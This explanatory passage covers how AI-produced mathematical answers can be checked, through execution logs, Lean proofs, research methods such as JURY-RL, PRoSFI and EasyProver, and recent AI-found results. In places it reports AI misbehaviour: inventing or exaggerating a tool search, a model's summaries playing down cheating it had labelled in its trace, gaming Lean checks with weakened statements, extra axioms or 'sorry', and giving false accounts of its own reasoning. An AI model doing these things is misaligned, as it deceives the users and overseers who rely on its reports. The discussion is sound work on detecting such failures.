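A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a model called the interpreter, because the model can write text that looks exactly like the interpreter's output. An execution log can settle the question. The software that runs the loop logs the code it sent to the interpreter, the time, the output and any error message, so a reader can check the model's claims against the log.

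Suppose a model writes that it searched every n up to 10,000 and found no square of the form 991n² + 1. The log could contain any of the following:

| Entry in the log | What follows |
|---|---|
| No call | The model invented the search |
| A search up to 1,000 that printed `[]` | The search took place, but the model exaggerated its range |
| A search up to 10,000 with 919 in place of 991 | The call was faulty |
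| The program shown earlier, which printed `[]` | The report is accurate |

If the model goes on to say that no such square exists for any n, the last entry shows exactly where its evidence stops.

The log is good evidence only if it covers every tool the model could use and the model cannot edit it. It is also more reliable than the model's summary. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries for users often played down or left out cheating strategies that were labelled as cheating in its trace.

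Anyone can also check a logged calculation by rerunning the code and comparing the output. This would expose a faulty interpreter or an altered log, but it would not show whether the model used the result. To test that, researchers would have to change the output and see whether the model's answer changes, as they did with sentences in reasoning traces.

A log also doesn't show whether the code fits the question. For the polygon problem, the log would contain a program that ran without errors and printed 940, the same as the model's answer.

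## Proofs checked by a computer

A program can test 991n² + 1 for ten thousand values of n, but a claim about every n needs a proof. A computer can also check the proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs work as intended, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

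### A theorem and its proof

In Lean, a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even can look like this:

```lean
theorem odd_add_odd (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a + 1) (hn : n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  refine ⟨a + b + 1, ?_⟩
  omega
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement. The four letters stand for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The assumptions `hm` and `hn` make m and n odd. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the theorem is that m + n = 2c for some c.

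The last two lines are the proof. The statement is the first goal, and commands called tactics reduce it to simpler goals until none remain (Kim and Yun, 2026, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*). Here `refine` supplies a + b + 1 as the number c, which leaves the goal m + n = 2(a + b + 1). Then `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves this goal from the two assumptions.

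Tactics are programs and can contain bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to be correct. They help to build a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it. If `omega` built a faulty argument, the kernel would reject it. Lean would also detect an error in the proof as written. For example, if the first tactic proposed a + b instead of a + b + 1, `omega` would fail because m + n is 2(a + b) + 2.

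### A misstated theorem that passes

Suppose the author of the statement carelessly reuses m and n where the new letters a and b belong:

```lean
theorem odd_add_odd_misstated (m n : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * m + 1) (hn : n = 2 * n + 1) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  refine ⟨0, ?_⟩
  omega
```

Lean accepts this as well. But m = 2m + 1 holds only for m = −1, which is not a natural number, so the theorem applies to no numbers. After the first tactic the goal is m + n = 0, and `omega` proves it because anything follows from an impossible assumption. If the statement ended in `2 * c + 1`, the same two lines would prove that the sum is odd.

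The kernel worked correctly both times. It checks whether a proof establishes the statement it receives, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant. The formulation needs a separate check, as with the wrong sign in the bakery program.

Readers of Computational Complexity discussed how far a Lean proof can be trusted. One warned that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalized. Another had heard that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them, and thought a result was more likely to go wrong because the problem was misstated. A third replied that an unsupervised group of AI agents might find such a bug.

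Models can also pass the check in simpler ways without proving the intended statement. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, list three: weakening the statement, adding a convenient axiom, and leaving in the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of part of a proof. Their system, EasyProver, blocks all three by freezing the statement before the search begins and using a separate program to reject any finished file that contains `sorry` or an unapproved axiom. The guarantee then depends on the frozen statement, the approved axioms and the kernel.

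EasyProver uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training. It proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized university competition problems, and all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. For every task, it looks for a proof of either the statement or its negation. This can expose a false statement, but not the misstated theorem about odd numbers, which is true but empty.

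### How often the translation goes wrong

Most mathematical questions are first written in ordinary language. To check an answer in Lean, a person or, more often, a model first has to translate the question into Lean's formal language.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of such a procedure while using it to train models without an answer key. For each problem, the model in training makes eight attempts, and its most common answer becomes the candidate. The system translates the problem and the candidate into a Lean statement, checks the translation for consistency and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward. For comparison, the researchers had a language model judge the answers directly.

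| Check | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and Lean proof | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Language model as judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |

Of the answers with an accepted Lean proof, 15.5% were wrong. The researchers attribute this to the steps before the proof, such as the translation, and not to Lean's logic. For every 1,000 right answers it checks, the Lean procedure would accept 880, along with about 161 wrong ones. Given the same mix of answers, the judge would accept 961 right ones and about 305 wrong ones.

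The 15.5% measures faulty translation only indirectly, because it leaves out mistranslated problems whose candidate answer happened to be right and may include errors in the answer key.

The bakery problem shows how a wrong answer can pass a proof check. Suppose 62 wins the vote because most attempts subtract the returned loaves. The correct translation into Lean would be 200 − (93 + 39) + 6 = 62, which is false, so no proof exists. But if the translating model also misreads "returned", it writes 200 − (93 + 39) − 6 = 62, which is true, and Lean accepts the proof at once.

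When no proof is found, the answer or the translation may be wrong, or the search may have stopped too soon. In that case, JURY-RL slightly penalizes the most common answer and spreads small rewards and penalties over the others. With Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an average score of 43.9% on nine tests, the same as training with the answer key. Rewarding the most common answer instead lowered the average to 34.2%, and the model solved none of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

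### Checking the steps of a trace

JURY-RL checks only the final answer. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wanted to reward valid steps as well. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, each with a list of premises and a statement to judge true or false. The puzzles came with formal versions of the premises and of both possible answers, so mistranslation of the question was not a concern.

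They first asked the model to write a complete Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning. It earned the full reward, which required a right answer and a verified proof, in only 13.77% of cases on a hard test set and 4.35% on a harder one. The proofs Lean accepted typically consisted of a single general-purpose tactic that had little to do with the written reasoning.

Their own method, PRoSFI, asks for less. After its reasoning, the model lists its steps in a fixed format. Each entry contains a conclusion in formal notation, the rule used, and the premises or earlier steps it depends on, of which there must be fewer than five. In one puzzle, the model has to judge the statement that Hattie does not gain community respect. Its list has two steps:

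1. Hattie has moral courage, and everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. So Hattie stands up for her principles.
2. If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. So the statement is false.

Lean or another automatic prover looks for a formal proof of each step, so the model does not have to write one. Small steps make the proof easy to find. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but a step fails, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

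The table shows the results in percent. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether the reasoning was sound. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Test set and training | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, final answers only | 91.31 | 21.97 | 76 |
| Hard, complete Lean proofs | 92.29 | 33.11 | 64 |
| Hard, PRoSFI | 92.97 | 76.07 | 18 |
| Harder, final answers only | 86.96 | 11.87 | 86 |
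| Harder, complete Lean proofs | 83.15 | 10.45 | 87 |
| Harder, PRoSFI | 91.94 | 56.10 | 39 |

After training on final answers alone, about three-quarters of the correct answers on the hard set followed faulty reasoning. That rate is far higher than those on GSM8K, partly because guessing true or false gives the right answer half the time. PRoSFI reduced the rate to 18% without lowering accuracy. The paper's text states that training on complete Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness, but its figures show this only for the hard set.

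PRoSFI also helped with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from 47.9% to 80.9%.

A response can earn the full reward and still contain faulty reasoning, because the prover checks the formal list and not the prose above it. Chen, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge this, so they used a language model to judge soundness. They also read ten responses from each of two models. They agreed with the judge on all ten from the model trained on final answers, but found it slightly too strict on the ten PRoSFI responses, five of which still contained an invalid deduction.

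### A verdict on every tactic

A model that writes its proofs directly in Lean produces no separate prose that could contain errors. Kim and Yun trained two such models, each with 7 billion parameters, and used Lean's error messages to grade individual tactics. Lean applies fixed rules, whereas the step graders trained on human labels only estimate whether a step is right.

In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. Later tactics count as failed because they build on a broken proof. Training combines these scores with the checker's result for the whole proof.

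The gains were small. On MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, one of the models proved 56.7% with 64 attempts per problem. Training on whole-proof verdicts alone added 1.2 points, and adding the scores for tactics brought the total gain to 2.5 points. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the same model's score fell from 19.1% to 19.0%. Ganguly and colleagues cite reports of recent systems scoring 100% on MiniF2F, so these models are weak by current standards.

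Lean accepts any legal step, even one that leads to a goal that can't be proved, so it may report an error later than the actual mistake. In the theorem about odd numbers, suppose the model proposes a + b as the number c. Lean accepts this tactic, because a + b is a natural number, and reports an error only at `omega`. The tactic with the bad choice then scores −0.05, and `omega` scores −0.1.

### A verdict in the network but not in the text

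Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to use a model's internal activity to tie its explanations to Lean's verdicts. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, on 1,000 examples, each with a theorem, a proof, Lean's verdict and a one-sentence rationale for the verdict. At the same time, they trained a small classifier to predict the verdict from GPT-2's activity as it processed the rationale. The classifier was right on all 200 test examples.

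They then paired proofs with the wrong rationales. One theorem assumes p and q and concludes "p and q". Lean accepts a proof that combines the two assumptions, but the researchers attached a rationale for rejecting it on the grounds that a proof of p alone is not enough. The classifier predicted rejection. Across 200 such conflicts, its predictions matched the rationale every time and Lean's verdict only 1% of the time. The activity over the rationale therefore reflected the claim in the rationale, whether or not the proof was correct.

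In another experiment, models had to explain short programs and label their properties, such as how running time grows with input size. A classifier recovered these properties from the models' internal activity during the explanation 98.6% of the time. The explanations were fluent but wrong. For a sorting program, one model gave the right labels but wrote that the program adds up a list. In a follow-up test, the explanations gave the right growth rate in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

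A correct verdict in the network's activity is therefore not evidence that the text expresses it. But the researchers had trained the models on explanations that did not match the programs, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary models. They call an explanation "unfaithful" when it describes a different program from the one the labels describe. They did not test whether the model relied on the explanation.

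### Two research results with Lean proofs

Proof checkers matter most when few people can judge an argument. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled two well-known questions in theoretical computer science, both with Lean proofs.

The first concerns a question from Cook (2026), *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*: given an expression in n variables that can be true or false, how long does it take to find out whether some choice of values makes it true? Trying every choice can take 2ⁿ attempts. In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

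The hypothesis is false. On October 26, OpenAI published an algorithm found by its AI that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, according to Aaronson (2026). The exponent per variable, 1/√log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any δ > 0 the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, posted two days later on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, called this the week's big news. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof.

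Someone still had to read the formal statement to check that it expressed the intended result. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that it does, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, so the Lean check covers the refutation but not the paper's stronger bound.

Szeider also calculated that "large enough" means at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. For anything smaller, the algorithm tries every choice. The theorem overturns the assumption behind many results about the difficulty of other problems, but the algorithm will not speed up any real computation. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily expect a practical speedup.

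The other result is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026, and Lean has verified the proof.

Seven years earlier, two mathematicians had announced a proof of the same conjecture in a 19-page preprint. Aaronson (2019), one of the researchers the conjecture is named after, found the proof plausible. He wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he had not yet checked it, but that "it looks very approachable and clear" and used the concepts he expected. The conjecture was still open in 2026, so the proof did not settle it.

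### A counterexample that needs no proof checker

Some results are so easy to confirm that checking them in Lean adds little. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send each point to another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one.

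In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Fable. It was short enough for a social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out. The map F sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
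- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these points, 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2, so the coordinates of the result are:

- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

No map can undo F, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points. We also need to check that the determinant is constant. It is −2 at the origin, and expanding it for general x, y and z takes longer but shows that all the other terms cancel, so it is −2 everywhere.

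A reader with some algebra can do all this without knowing how Fable found the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map in Isabelle, another proof checker (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They proved that the determinant is −2 everywhere, that the three points have the same image and that the map has no polynomial inverse. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

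### What a checked proof leaves open

If a model proves a theorem in Lean and then gives a false account of how it found the proof, as Claude gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, the theorem is still true. Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, not the model's account of it. For the same reason, an accepted proof doesn't show whether the model worked from first principles, combined known arguments or remembered a proof from its training data. Finding that out still requires experiments on the reasoning trace or the network.

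People can also trust a checked proof before they understand it. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, had wanted since 2016 to strengthen one of his own theorems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that he had not had time to look at OpenAI's proof of the stronger version, but presumed it was correct because there was supposedly a Lean formalization.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by showing that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, checking the proof with the proof checker Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Computational Complexity notes that researchers can now also use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way others can follow. The mathematician Tristan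 Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, held back one of his own results because its Lean check had not finished.

Reading the formal proof is seldom a good way to understand a result, because it can be far longer than the human version. One reader of the blog reports that some basic theorems about Turing machines became about 1,000 times as long when formalized.

Whether a computer can check an answer depends on the kind of question:

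| Question | What a computer can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Do these three points have the same image under F? | The whole answer, by calculation | Nothing further |
| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis false? | A Lean proof | Whether the formal statement expresses the hypothesis |
| How many loaves does the bakery have left? | The arithmetic | Whether the equation fits the story |
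| Was Karachi part of Alexander's conquests? | Only whether the answer follows from stated facts | Whether those facts are true |
| Did a hint in the prompt change the model's answer? | Whether the answer changes when someone removes the hint | Whether the written steps were the model's real reasons |

Computer programs are an intermediate case, because people can state precisely what many of them should do. Ganguly and colleagues had a model solve programming exercises in Rust, then used another tool to translate each program into Lean. Of 2,356 exercises, 2,045 passed every stage, including a test that the Rust and Lean versions gave the same outputs on sample inputs. A model then wrote claims about the programs, such as that a program never fails or that its result always stays within certain limits. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 claims, with a limit of 30 minutes per claim.

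A proof of this kind can cover every possible input, including ones so large that a number no longer fits in the computer's memory format, which ordinary tests easily miss. But the proof applies only to the Lean version. The sample inputs are the evidence that the Rust program behaves the same way, and someone still has to judge whether the proven claim captures what the program is meant to do.
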